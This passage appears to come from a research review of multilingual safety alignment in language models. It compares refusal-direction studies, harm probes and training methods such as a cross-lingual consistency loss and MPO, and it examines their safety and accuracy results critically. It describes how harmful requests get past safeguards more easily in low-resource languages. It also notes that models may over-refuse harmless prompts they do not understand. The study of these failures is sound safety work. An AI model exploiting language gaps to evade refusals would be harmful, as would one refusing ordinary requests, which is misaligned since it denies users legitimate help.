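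Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker safeguards outside English to poorer separation between harmful and harmless prompts. This part of their evidence is correlational, and the explanation fits their own measurements poorly. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which has a maximum of 1 and is higher when clusters are tighter and better separated. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German, yet it complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

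Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B with three more. Strengthening the English direction cut compliance with harmful requests from 25% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The English direction therefore works in Bashkir and Tajik too, but only partly. At the layer used for English, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one, with a cosine of −0.01, but the two were better aligned five to ten layers later.

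Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a more pessimistic result for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They took the average hidden state of harmful prompts minus that of safe prompts, once in English ($r_{\text{en}}$) and once in each target language ($r_\ell$). Their main measure is the share of the English difference that the target language retains:

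$$\text{retained component} = \frac{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_{\text{en}}} = \cos(r_{\text{en}}, r_\ell)\,\frac{\lVert r_\ell\rVert}{\lVert r_{\text{en}}\rVert}$$

This share was below 10%, and often negative, in eleven of twelve combinations of model and language at layer 16 of Mistral, Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Native speakers also rewrote the translated prompts in local idiom, but this hardly changed the direction of $r_\ell$.

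Oppong and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. They also warn that their models split Amharic words into many fragments, which could distort the hidden states for reasons unrelated to safety. Their choice of safe prompts is a bigger problem. The English ones came from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi ones from a translation corpus, and the others from Aya, a collection of multilingual instructions. Each difference therefore reflects not only harm but also other differences between the two datasets, such as topic, length and phrasing. These other differences vary between languages, which would lower the cosine even in a model that represented harm identically in all of them. The safe prompts could also explain why the local rewriting had so little effect, since both versions of $r_\ell$ subtract the same safe average.

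### How far the findings conflict

The June and August studies are less at odds than their titles suggest, because Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models encode the harmful concepts without connecting them to refusal. A small retained component is also compatible with a high AUC. Suppose the average scores of harmful and harmless English prompts differ by 100 units, and a target language retains 8% of that difference, or 8 units. If the scores within each group follow a bell curve, the AUC is 0.92 with a standard deviation of 4 units and 0.61 with a standard deviation of 20. The retained component does not include this spread, so it can't show whether the two groups overlap.

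The negative values are harder to reconcile. Both studies tested Swahili and Amharic in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In three of these four combinations of language and model, Oppong and colleagues found that literal translations of harmful prompts scored slightly lower on average than safe prompts. That would normally put the AUC below 0.5, but in the June study it was far above 0.5 in every language. The studies used different prompts and layers, and one derived its direction from English alone while the other used ten languages. Any of these differences could explain the discrepancy.

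The choice of harmless prompts can also make a model look better than it is. The June study took its harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions that differ from harmful requests in many ways besides harm. A probe could use those other differences to rank the prompts correctly. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested this by training probes on English prompts only and applying them to nine other languages. With Alpaca as the harmless set, the AUC in Qwen2.5-7B was at least 0.977 in every language. They also used XSTest, which pairs unsafe prompts with safe ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. With XSTest, the AUC stayed above 0.93 in the high- and mid-resource languages but fell to 0.79 in Telugu and Swahili and 0.56 in Amharic. Aya-Expanse-8B, a model built for multilingual use,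 showed the same pattern.

Part of that fall may come from translation, because a double meaning like that of "kill" can disappear in Amharic. Balani and Panda checked translation quality by translating the prompts back into English. Telugu and Vietnamese scored about equally well, yet the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and 0.02 in Vietnamese. Poor translation in general is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, although their check measures overlapping strings of characters and could miss a lost double meaning. With only nine languages, they could not separate the effect of scarce training text from the effect of splitting words into many tokens.

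A probe trained on English can also miss harm that a model represents differently in other languages. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) trained a separate probe in each of 18 languages, using 385 harmful prompts and harmless versions that differ only in the harmful phrase. In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, the AUC was generally at least 0.85, although the models often complied with harmful requests in these languages. In Yoruba and Zulu, it was close to chance in the late layers. These probes can still rely on tone, since one pair contrasts "inciting violence" with "encouraging peace", so the high AUCs are less reliable evidence than the low ones.

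Three of these studies tested Swahili and Amharic in the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. The table's refusal rates come from *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, its AUCs from Balani and Panda, and its retained components (for literal translations) from Oppong and colleagues.

| Measurement in Qwen2.5-7B | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 22.9% | 4.4% |
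| Harmless requests refused | 9.0% | 5.4% |
| AUC, everyday harmless prompts | 0.991 | 0.977 |
| AUC, harmless prompts that sound dangerous | 0.786 | 0.561 |
| Retained component | −1.1% | −1.2% |
| Harmful requests refused with the gate | 56.6% | 32.2% |

In Swahili, the model refuses harmful requests more often than harmless ones, and the probe still works fairly well on the harder prompts. In Amharic, it refuses both equally rarely, and the probe performs close to chance. Most likely, both explanations hold, for different languages: in Swahili, much of the harm signal is present but too weak or in the wrong place, while in Yoruba and Zulu, and probably Amharic, the signal is poor. Results from two languages in one model can only illustrate this pattern, but Ifebi and colleagues found a similar division in three models.

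### Similarity before and after consistency training

Bu and colleagues examined the hidden states of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct before and after training. For each of 20 test prompts, they computed the Gram matrix $Z^\top Z$, which holds the cosines between the vectors for the ten languages, and averaged the 20 matrices. In the original model, only a few pairs of languages were very similar, and DPO alone left the similarities uneven. After DPO with the consistency loss, all pairs were very similar. The vectors had evidently passed the range of cosines in which that loss has its strongest effect.

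This shows that the loss worked as designed. The cosines determine the loss, so the matrices only remeasure, on new prompts, what training had optimised. They don't show why the answers became safer, because the same training changed both the similarity and the answers, and an average over 20 prompts can't show whether the answers changed most where the vectors moved most. Neither the matrices nor the loss can show whether harmful and harmless Swahili prompts are still distinguishable.

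Results from the same paper show that a model can become safer without its hidden states being uniformly similar across languages. DPO alone had already made answers in Bengali safer. SDRRL, which trains the model on its own answers from well-resourced languages and their translations, raised the safety rate in Swahili from 6% to 64%, although similarity remained weak for most pairs of languages. A better test of the premise would be to move the hidden state of a harmful Swahili prompt towards its English counterpart in the original model and see whether the model begins to refuse.

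### What each explanation predicts for an added term

If the harm signal is present but weak, a consistency loss can work by moving Swahili hidden states into the region where English ones lead to refusal. A narrower term that strengthened only the component along the refusal direction should then improve safety by a similar amount and, because it changes the hidden states less, reduce general ability less. The results with the gate support the prediction about general ability, since exam accuracy did not fall. A similar safety gain is doubtful for Qwen, which refused 57% of harmful Swahili requests with the gate, while the model that Bu and colleagues trained responded safely to 93% of the harmful Swahili requests in their test. This comparison is rough because the prompts and criteria differ, but it fits the finding that many of Qwen's failures persist after the signal is strengthened.

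If the signal is missing, a narrower loss term has little to strengthen. Changing the whole representation is then the more suitable fix, but also the riskier one, because neither loss penalises refusing harmless requests. A model that cannot tell harmless requests from harmful ones in Amharic may learn to refuse both. If this explanation is right, over-refusal should rise along with the safety rate, most of all for harmless requests that sound dangerous. Testing this requires such requests in the low-resource languages, written or checked by native speakers to preserve their double meanings.

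## Training experiments with the consistency loss

A model can have a low consistency loss whether it behaves well or badly, so only training runs can show what adding the loss does to a model. Most of the evidence comes from Bu and colleagues. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B once with DPO alone and once with DPO plus the consistency loss, then compared the results with the original models.

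### Data and tests

The training prompts come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset in which annotators labelled pairs of answers for harmlessness and helpfulness. Bu and colleagues used answers from one model, Alpaca3-8B, and kept only pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. They also dropped prompts that GPT-4o failed to translate or translated poorly. This left 2,835 prompts for training and 180 for testing. Each prompt exists in five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Russian, Japanese and Arabic) and five low-resource ones (Bengali, Swahili, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish). Training adjusted all model parameters.

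The filter kept only prompts that Alpaca3-8B had answered unsafely. The model therefore gets little practice with ordinary requests, and the experiments do not test for over-refusal.

The training text, including the translated prompts, comes to only about 1.8 million tokens. Bu and colleagues count about 15 million for the rival method MPO and about 64 million for LDR, which uses the gap between a model's stronger and weaker languages as a training signal. These figures cover only the training text, not the effort of producing it.

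GPT-4o judged the answers in both safety tests. For the 180 held-out prompts, it scored each answer from 0 to 10, with scores above 5 meaning the answer was safe. One prompt changes the share of safe answers in a single language by 0.56 percentage points. For MultiJail, which includes five languages that were not in the training data, GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe or invalid. MMLU and MMMLU-lite measured general ability.

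### Safety in ten languages

The table gives the safety rates on the held-out prompts, in per cent. The averages cover all ten languages.

| Language | Qwen before | Qwen, DPO | Qwen, DPO with added term | Gemma before | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, DPO with added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.33 | 99.44 | 99.44 | 95.56 | 95.00 | 98.33 |
| Chinese | 96.11 | 98.33 | 96.67 | 95.56 | 94.59 | 98.39 |
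| Bengali | 53.33 | 70.56 | 95.00 | 92.22 | 91.98 | 95.56 |
| Swahili | 6.11 | 7.22 | 92.78 | 94.44 | 90.91 | 95.56 |
| Urdu | 33.89 | 50.56 | 92.78 | 93.89 | 92.51 | 97.22 |
| Pashto | 21.11 | 30.00 | 91.11 | 41.11 | 48.66 | 95.00 |
| Kurdish | 12.22 | 17.22 | 97.22 | 18.89 | 16.58 | 95.00 |
| Average | 59.55 | 66.44 | 95.94 | 81.78 | 81.52 | 96.83 |

For Qwen, DPO alone raised the average by 6.89 points, and adding the consistency loss raised it by another 29.50. English results did not get worse, although the loss has no term to protect them.

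Gemma's answers were already more than 90% safe in eight languages before training, and DPO on English data left its average safety almost unchanged. About five sixths of the gain from adding the consistency loss came from Pashto and Kurdish. Before training, Swahili was Qwen's least safe language but one of Gemma's safe ones, so whether a language is "low-resource" is a poor guide to where a particular model fails.

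The spread between languages also shrank. The standard deviation of Qwen's ten rates was 36 points before training, 35 after DPO and 2.7 with the added term. The paper gives the corresponding variance as 0.07 in one table and 0.70 in another, but the ten rates support 0.07. A variance of 0.70 would mean a standard deviation of 8.4 points, and the rates lie between 91.11 and 99.44, so their standard deviation can't exceed half that range, or 4.2 points.

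Some of the Gemma figures are also inconsistent. The ten rates with the added term average 96.51, slightly below the printed average of 96.83. Nine of the ten DPO rates cannot come from a test of 180 prompts. The Pashto rate, for example, matches 91 safe answers out of 187, so the DPO baseline was apparently tested on a slightly larger set.

A bigger discrepancy affects pairwise agreement (PAG), the share of language pairs in which the model behaves alike on the same prompt. According to the paper, Gemma's PAG rose from 0.78 under DPO to 0.9989 with the added term, but its safety rates allow at most 0.985, averaged over all 45 pairs. For example, if 98% of answers are safe in one language and 95% in another, the two languages must differ on at least 3% of the prompts. These errors are small next to the gains in Pashto and Kurdish, but they make differences of a point or less unreliable.

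#### What changed in Swahili

Before training, many of Qwen's Swahili answers were probably invalid rather than harmful. Its safety rate on the held-out prompts and its attack success rate on MultiJail add up to 101% in English and 86% in Bengali, but only 37% in Swahili. The sums are rough because the two tests use different prompts, but that alone is unlikely to explain why the Swahili sum is 63 points short of 100%.

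A later experiment supports this reading. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the newer Qwen-3-8B after applying their own safety training. On MultiJail, 57% of the model's Swahili answers were invalid and only 7% were unsafe. They found this pattern only in Qwen models answering in Swahili. In other models and languages, unsafe answers made up most of the failures.

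Much of the Swahili gain in Bu and colleagues' experiment therefore probably came from replacing useless answers with safe ones. In one of their published examples, the original model rambled about maize in Kenya, and the trained model asked, in English, for the question to be rephrased. MultiJail is a better measure of the drop in harmful Swahili answers. The attack success rate there was 31% before training, 25% after DPO and 0.6% with the added term.

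#### Languages outside the training data

MultiJail includes Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese, which the consistency loss did not compare with English. Here are the average attack success rates, in per cent.

| Model and languages | Before | DPO | DPO with added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, five languages in training | 17.27 | 10.54 | 0.70 |
| Qwen, five other languages | 8.06 | 3.62 | 0.51 |
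| Gemma, five languages in training | 4.38 | 2.73 | 0.32 |
| Gemma, five other languages | 4.13 | 2.79 | 0.38 |

For Qwen in the five other languages, the rates correspond to 57 harmful answers out of 1,575 with DPO alone and 8 with the added term, so the effect extended beyond the languages in the training data. This was a fairly easy test because DPO on English had already removed more than half of the failures, and Javanese is the only low-resource language among the five. A harder test would leave out of training a language in which the model initially does as badly as Qwen did in Kurdish or Pashto.

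### Smaller models and other alignment losses

Bu and colleagues repeated the experiment on two smaller Qwen-2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The averages for the five low-resource languages in this table are calculated from their rates for each language.

| Size | All ten, before | All ten, DPO | All ten, with added term | Low-resource, before | Low-resource, DPO | Low-resource, with added term |
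|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 50.2 | 66.5 | 94.1 | 15.6 | 37.3 | 93.0 |
| 3 billion | 53.7 | 63.7 | 92.5 | 16.1 | 30.1 | 88.9 |
| 7 billion | 59.6 | 66.4 | 95.9 | 25.3 | 35.1 | 93.8 |

English DPO alone raised safety in the low-resource languages by 22 points in the smallest model, 14 in the middle one and 10 in the largest. Bu and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that small models make more use of representations shared between languages, while larger ones develop separate regions for each. If this pattern holds more widely, adding a multilingual loss term becomes more useful as models grow, because English training carries over less. Three sizes of one model family are too few to extend the trend to models ten times larger.

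The smallest model may have reached its 93% safety rate by refusing prompts it didn't understand. A model with 1.5 billion parameters has little command of Pashto or Kurdish, and Bu and colleagues suggest that trained models block prompts when they are uncertain of the meaning. The paper reports exam scores only for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and for Gemma, so we can't tell from them how much general ability the smaller models lost.

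The consistency loss also worked when SFT, SimPO or ORPO replaced DPO as the alignment loss. SimPO is a relative of DPO, and ORPO combines imitation of the preferred answer with a penalty on the other one. Neither needs a reference model. With all three, adding the consistency loss raised safety in the low-resource languages and roughly preserved it in the high-resource ones. The gains were larger with DPO and SimPO than with SFT and ORPO. Bu and colleagues conclude that the consistency loss spreads to other languages whatever safety the alignment loss produces in the anchor language, but cannot exceed it.

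Bu and colleagues report only safety results for these pairings. The choice of alignment loss may affect general ability more than adding the consistency loss. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, which also used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct but with different training data, SFT lowered MMMLU accuracy from 58.26 to 50.55, while DPO lowered it only to 58.04. A developer who adds the consistency loss to an SFT pipeline therefore can't assume that general ability will drop as little as it did in Bu and colleagues' experiments with DPO.

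### The cost in exam accuracy

Five of the 14 languages in MMMLU-lite (Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Japanese and Swahili) were also in the training data. The other nine are French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Yoruba. Separating the two groups shows where accuracy fell. As before, positive values are losses of accuracy and negative values are gains.

| Model and exam | Before | DPO | DPO with added term | Cost of DPO | Cost of added term |
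|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU (English) | 76.37 | 76.22 | 76.30 | 0.15 | −0.08 |
| Qwen, five languages in training | 51.17 | 49.69 | 48.51 | 1.48 | 1.18 |
| Qwen, nine other languages | 57.37 | 57.32 | 54.97 | 0.05 | 2.35 |
| Qwen, all 14 | 55.16 | 54.59 | 52.66 | 0.57 | 1.93 |
| Gemma, MMLU (English) | 74.34 | 73.79 | 73.58 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Gemma, five languages in training | 51.40 | 50.89 | 53.54 | 0.51 | −2.65 |
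| Gemma, nine other languages | 48.05 | 48.37 | 55.20 | −0.32 | −6.83 |
| Gemma, all 14 | 49.25 | 49.27 | 54.61 | −0.02 | −5.34 |

Adding the consistency loss lowered Qwen's accuracy twice as much in the nine languages outside the training data as in the five inside it. A safety gain in Swahili and Pashto may therefore make the model less accurate for speakers of French or Hindi, even though the consistency loss never used a French or Hindi prompt. Bu and colleagues publish only the group averages, so it's unclear whether the drop was spread evenly over the nine languages or concentrated in one or two, such as Yoruba.

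Qwen's 1.93-point drop across all 14 languages with the added term is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions. The exam has 19,950 questions, and if the answers were independent, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of about half a point. The 0.57-point drop with DPO is close to that error, while the drop with the added term is nearly four times as large as the error and Gemma's gain is more than ten times as large. This calculation leaves out the variation between training runs that comes from changing the order of the data, and Bu and colleagues report no repeat runs that would measure it.

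English MMLU barely moved in either model. Someone who checked only the English exam would conclude that the added term is free.

### Why Gemma's score rose

Bu and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to the quality of their multilingual representations. They think Gemma is the stronger multilingual model and so withstands the changes better, while Qwen suffers more interference when "no explicit constraint is placed on general-purpose features".

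Other tests support the premise. *MuBench* (2025), which compares models in 61 languages, found that the base version of Gemma-2-9B outperformed the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 11 of 12 tasks. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), written by Qwen's developers, shows the instruction-trained Gemma scoring higher than its Qwen counterpart on seven of nine multilingual tests, including mathematics and instruction following.

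Resilience would explain a small loss, but not Gemma's gain of 5.34 points. The training data contained no exam questions and no new facts about law or physics. The premise also doesn't fit the experiment's own scores, since the untrained Gemma was six points behind the untrained Qwen on MMMLU-lite.

The untrained Gemma's score looks too low. It answered 48% of the questions correctly in the nine languages that include French, German, Spanish and Italian, but 51% in the five that include Bengali and Swahili. Qwen scored higher in the first group than in the second, which is more plausible. In the Qwen report, Gemma's score on a machine-translated version of MMLU also looks oddly low (46.72, compared with 66.98 for Qwen), since Gemma was slightly ahead on comparable exams in Arabic, Japanese and Turkish.

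Another study makes the low score harder to accept. *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested a Gemma model on translated exam questions and checked only whether it gave the right option letter. Without any supporting text, the model scored 75.5 in Italian, 72.5 in Indonesian, 66.7 in Korean and 78.2 in Portuguese. If Gemma-2-9B did equally well in these four languages, a nine-language average of 48.05 would mean that it averaged about 28% in French, German, Hindi, Spanish and Yoruba, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model version and the questions may differ between the studies, so this is only a plausibility check.

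The scores may have risen because safety training changed how the model phrased its answers. Bu and colleagues ran both exams with OpenCompass, an open-source testing toolkit. If a toolkit has to find the chosen letter in the model's written answer, it can mark a correct answer wrong because of unexpected phrasing. Safety training could make such phrasing less common, for example by making the model answer in English more often, and the score would rise without any gain in knowledge. The gain could also be real, since a model that represents a Spanish question more like an English one might make better use of what it learned in English. The languages in the training data should then have gained most, but they gained less than half as much as the others.

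Counting the answers in which the toolkit found no letter, before and after training, would help decide between these explanations. Without that count, Gemma's result is weak evidence that the added term improves general ability. It is somewhat better evidence that the term did no great damage, since the model did score 54.61 after training.

### What sets the price

All of the following experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and DPO. The first three varied the weight, the temperature and the layer.

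As the weight $\lambda$ on the consistency loss increased, safety and agreement between languages rose until about 0.8. English MMLU accuracy stayed flat at all weights. MMMLU-lite accuracy was above the original model's at weights of 0.2 to 0.4 and declined at 0.8 and above. The main experiment ended 2.50 points below the original model, so its weight was probably too high to avoid harming accuracy. Qwen's gains at low weights also weaken the idea that only a strong multilingual model like Gemma can benefit from the loss.

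Raising the temperature $\tau$ made the model safer but reduced its multilingual accuracy, and lowering it had the opposite effect. This fits the shape of the loss, whose effect on the model fades earlier at low temperatures.

The choice of layer had a similar effect. Applying the loss to later layers increased safety, which was highest and most stable near the end of the network. Multilingual accuracy improved with middle-to-late layers but dropped at the final layer. This agrees with *AlignX*'s observation that the languages separate again in the later layers. The final layer, which the main experiments used, is therefore the safest choice but reduces multilingual accuracy. A developer who can accept slightly less safety may be able to avoid much of the drop in accuracy by applying the loss a few layers earlier.

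#### Projection, cosine loss and translation quality

Each of the other variants changed one part of the method, and the paper gives exact figures for them. The last column is the MMMLU-lite accuracy after DPO alone (54.59) minus the variant's accuracy.

| Variant | Safety rate | MMLU | MMMLU-lite | Cost of added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 66.44 | 76.22 | 54.59 | – |
| Consistency loss, main setting | 95.94 | 76.30 | 52.66 | 1.93 |
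| No projection | 98.11 | 76.55 | 47.35 | 7.24 |
| Autoencoder in place of the projection | 83.17 | 76.54 | 47.37 | 7.22 |
| Cosine loss | 98.05 | 76.17 | 45.92 | 8.67 |
| Open-source translations | 96.83 | 76.26 | 47.81 | 6.78 |
| Corrupted translations | 96.56 | 76.43 | 45.84 | 8.75 |

Removing the projection, which keeps the loss from affecting parts of the hidden state, made the model slightly safer but lowered its accuracy by 5.31 points more than the main setting did. An autoencoder, a small network that compresses the hidden state and learns to reconstruct it, did worse than the simple projection on both safety and accuracy, and only 59% of its answers in Swahili were safe. A more elaborate way of extracting the representation is therefore not necessarily better.

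The translation experiment may matter most in practice. Bu and colleagues replaced the GPT-4o translations with ones from NLLB, an open-source translation model that scored lower on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. In another version, they damaged 30% of the GPT-4o translations by cutting them short or inserting random characters and unrelated text. Safety stayed the same or rose slightly in both cases, but the added term reduced accuracy three and a half times as much with NLLB, and four and a half times as much with the damaged text, as it did with the original translations.

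Good translations are hardest to get for the languages that most need the method. A developer who adds a language that GPT-4o translates poorly should expect a drop in general ability closer to 7 or 9 points than to 2. Neither the safety rate nor English MMLU would show this drop.

If safety spread because the model learned that two prompts have the same meaning, damaging nearly a third of the translations should have weakened it. The remaining 70% may have been enough, or the model may have learned something coarser, such as answering cautiously whenever a prompt in these languages resembles the training data. Since almost all training prompts invite harm, the loss would reward that behavior equally well. Testing harmless prompts in the same languages would distinguish the two explanations, but the experiments did not include any.

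#### An exchange rate between safety and accuracy

Dividing the accuracy lost by the safety gained gives a price for each step. Going from DPO alone to the consistency loss costs

$$\frac{54.59-52.66}{95.94-66.44}=\frac{1.93}{29.50}\approx 0.07$$

points of multilingual accuracy per point of safety. Going on from the consistency loss to the cosine loss costs

$$\frac{52.66-45.92}{98.05-95.94}=\frac{6.74}{2.11}\approx 3.2$$

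points. The second step is nearly fifty times as expensive as the first. Dropping the projection is a similar bargain, at about 2.4 points of accuracy per point of safety.

The trade-off looks less extreme when measured by the failures that remain. Of the 1,800 test answers, 180 in each of ten languages, about 73 were not rated safe with the consistency loss and about 35 with the cosine loss. The cosine loss thus removed about half of the remaining failures, but it led to about 1,340 more wrong answers on the exam. These counts don't determine how many correct exam answers are worth giving up to avoid one harmful answer. That depends on what the model is for, and the developers of a public chatbot and a homework tutor could reasonably choose differently.

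The first step also depends on the main setting being as good as it looks. In the table of variants, this setting loses 1.93 points on the general-ability exams, while every altered version loses between 6.78 and 8.75. If Bu and colleagues chose it because it scored best on those same exams, some of its advantage may be luck, and a new run would probably do a little worse. A few repeat runs with different random seeds would show how stable the 1.93-point loss is.

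### A retest with newer models

Another team, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), has since used the consistency loss as a baseline for its own method in *One Anchor for All*. They trained three models that accept both images and text: Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen3-VL-8B. Their test prompts combine a picture with a question, and the harm lies mainly in one or the other. Any answer that the judge model, Qwen-Guard, did not class as safe counted as a successful attack.

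The paper reports average results for the consistency loss separately for six languages in the training data (Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese and Spanish) and four others (Arabic, Finnish, Norwegian and Russian). Weighting the two averages by the number of languages makes them comparable with another of the paper's experiments, which simply fine-tuned each model on English safety data. The table shows attack success rates across all ten languages, in per cent.

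| Model and source of harm | Before | English fine-tuning | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, image | 30.1 | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B, text | 29.3 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| Llama-3.2-11B, image | 23.6 | 13.5 | 14.2 |
| Llama-3.2-11B, text | 16.2 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, image | 30.7 | 17.7 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, text | 19.6 | 9.3 | 11.9 |

Training with the consistency loss lowered the attack success rate by 35% to 72%, much less than the more than 90% that Bu and colleagues found on MultiJail. In five of the six rows, fine-tuning in English without the loss did slightly better. On these figures, the consistency loss added little or nothing to ordinary safety training.

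There are good reasons not to read this as a refutation. None of the ten languages is low-resource, and the untrained models failed in English about as often as in several of the others, so the consistency loss had only a small gap to close. The comparison is also less controlled than that of Bu and colleagues, who changed only the added term. Here the training data and settings may also differ between the two columns. Shi and colleagues also had more reason to tune their own method than a rival's. The retest does suggest that the large gains depend on large initial differences between languages, and that a developer whose model is equally unsafe in every language would gain little from the term.

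The attack success rates also depend heavily on the judge. When Shi and colleagues replaced Qwen-Guard with Llama-Guard, the rates for the Qwen model trained with the consistency loss were 5.9% for images and 4.4% for text, about a third of the figures above.

Shi and colleagues give no exam scores for the models they trained with this loss, so the only measured declines in general ability come from Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, two small models from 2024. Larger models may decline less. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), which studied refusal training in several languages without this loss, found only minor declines in general knowledge and fluency in its larger models, such as a Llama with 70 billion parameters.

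## Experiments with other ways to carry safety across languages

The consistency loss acts on how the model represents prompts, while several other methods train the model to favour or reproduce safe answers in each language. Most of these methods replace the alignment loss, and some need answers in every language. Rival teams have rerun two of them on their own data, which provides an independent test of the claims about general ability.

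### MPO: matching the reward gap

For a prompt $x$ with a safe answer $y_w$ and an unsafe answer $y_l$, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, define the reward gap as

$$\mathrm{RG} = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w\mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l\mid x)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. Dividing by it corrects for length, because refusals tend to be short and harmful answers long. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap in English was 1.58, so a typical token of the safe answer was about 4.9 times as probable as a typical token of the unsafe one. In Swahili the gap was 0.05, a ratio of only 1.05.

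To see whether the gap is related to safety, Zhao and colleagues translated 100 prompts and their answers from PKU-SafeRLHF and measured both the gap and safety in three models. Their ASR is the percentage of answers that are not meaningful refusals, so gibberish counts as a failure.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B, gap | ASR | Gemma-2-9B, gap | ASR | Qwen2.5-7B, gap | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
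| English | 1.58 | 9 | 2.32 | 0 | 1.87 | 13 |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22 | 0.69 | 9 | 1.81 | 9 |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 15 | 0.76 | 4 | 0.78 | 20 |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50 | 0.44 | 14 | 0.69 | 21 |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 55 | 0.42 | 24 | 0.14 | 69 |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57 | 0.41 | 26 | 0.20 | 98 |

Within each model, a larger gap mostly goes with a lower ASR. The clearest exception is Qwen, which fails far more often in Swahili than in Bengali even though its gap is larger in Swahili. Invalid answers probably explain this. A model can assign a higher probability to a prewritten safe answer in Swahili than to an unsafe one and still be unable to write a safe answer itself, and a wider gap would not fix that.

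#### The two parts of the loss

MPO trains the gap in each target language $t$ towards the gap in the dominant language $d$, usually English:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(\beta\,\mathrm{RG}^t - \mathrm{RG}^d\big)^2\right]$$

$\mathrm{RG}^t$ comes from the model being trained and $\mathrm{RG}^d$ from a frozen copy, so the value to match is fixed for each prompt. The final runs used a $\beta$ of 1 or 1.5. At 1.5, the loss is lowest when the target language's gap is two thirds of the English gap.

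DPO always rewards a wider gap, but less and less as the gap grows. MPO's squared loss is lowest at a finite target gap, so training shrinks any gap that exceeds the target. According to the paper's appendix, training preserves or even enlarges such a gap, but the gradient derived there shrinks it. The gradient fits one of the paper's experiments, in which Zhao and colleagues used the tiny Bengali gap as the target for Llama-3.1 and the average ASR on MultiJail rose from 31.91% to 58.20%.

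The other part of the loss keeps the dominant language in place:

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h^d - h^d_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2\right]$$

MPO's full loss is $\mathcal{L}_1 + \mathcal{L}_2$. The second term penalises any change in the hidden state of the last token of an English prompt, relative to a frozen copy of the model. The sum contains neither the SFT nor the DPO loss, so MPO replaces the alignment loss.

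MPO needs only a small number of safe and unsafe answers in each language. Zhao and colleagues took 100 English prompts, had the model write a refusal to each, and paired it with the unsafe answer from the dataset. They then translated these into six other languages with Google Translate, for a total of 700 pairs.

#### Safety and general ability

The next table compares each model before and after MPO. MT-Bench consists of open-ended two-turn questions, and GPT-4o scores the answers from 1 to 10. MGSM is a set of 250 school mathematics problems in several languages. The rows for other languages cover six languages, or three for MGSM.

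| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After | Gemma-2-9B, before | After | Qwen2.5-7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail ASR, six languages | 31.91 | 5.98 | 10.95 | 6.77 | 37.62 | 30.32 |
| MT-Bench, English | 7.31 | 7.25 | 7.71 | 7.83 | 7.77 | 7.77 |
| MT-Bench, other languages | 4.81 | 4.92 | 6.60 | 6.63 | 5.58 | 5.59 |
| MMMLU, English | 67.70 | 67.10 | 73.40 | 73.40 | 72.50 | 72.20 |
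| MMMLU, other languages | 45.35 | 44.67 | 55.97 | 55.92 | 50.43 | 50.70 |
| MGSM, English | 88.00 | 88.00 | 90.00 | 90.80 | 87.20 | 88.40 |
| MGSM, other languages | 40.13 | 44.67 | 72.93 | 74.80 | 41.20 | 41.33 |

Llama's safety improved the most. DPO on the same 700 pairs lowered its ASR only to 14.65%, and ORPO, the best of the other methods, lowered it to 11.48%. Qwen's ASR fell by only about a fifth, largely because its ASR in Swahili barely dropped, from 98.10% to 92.38%. Targeting the English gap left Qwen's average ASR at 35.61%, and targeting the Chinese gap worked better.

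Most of the general-ability scores barely changed. The largest losses were in Llama's exam scores in the weakest languages, which fell 1.9 points in Swahili and 1.3 in Bengali. Llama's gain in mathematics came almost entirely from Swahili, where its score rose from 40.8 to 53.6. SFT and ORPO produced gains at least as large, so matching the reward gap does not explain the improvement.

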